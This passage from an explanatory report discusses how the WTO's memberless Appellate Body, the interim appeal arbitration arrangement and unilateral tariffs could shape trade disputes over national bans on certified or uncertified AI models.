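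Panels still hear new cases, but a losing government can keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing to the empty tribunal. The WTO's legal affairs director counted 25 of these "appeals into the void", according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. The WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026) lists 34 participants in March, including China, the EU, Japan and Britain, but not the United States or India. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that in late October the WTO's head urged Indonesia to join.

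The legal consequences of an AI ban could therefore depend on whose models it covered. If the EU banned uncertified Chinese models, China could get a binding ruling against the EU. If the ban covered American models and the EU lost before a panel, the EU could keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

The United States might impose tariffs instead of suing. It put extra duties of 25% and 12.5% on many Brazilian products after investigations under Section 301 of its own trade law. Brazil asked for a WTO panel on 24 November, and the United States blocked the request. Brazil can ask again, and a second request normally succeeds. But if the United States lost, it could stall the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

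A strict country like A is now less likely to face a binding ruling against its AI rules, at least in disputes with members outside the arbitration arrangement. But it is less protected if a larger country imposes tariffs to punish it for those rules. Canada withdrew its digital tax within days of an American threat, before any trade judge could have ruled on either side's conduct.

Spisak reports that the United States also wants to rethink the most-favoured-nation rule, and that its trade representative has asked whether the equal treatment it requires could become conditional. If members agreed to this, a coalition could more easily reserve its markets for countries with certified AI rules. But the United States could use the same freedom to charge higher tariffs on countries whose AI rules it considered too strict.
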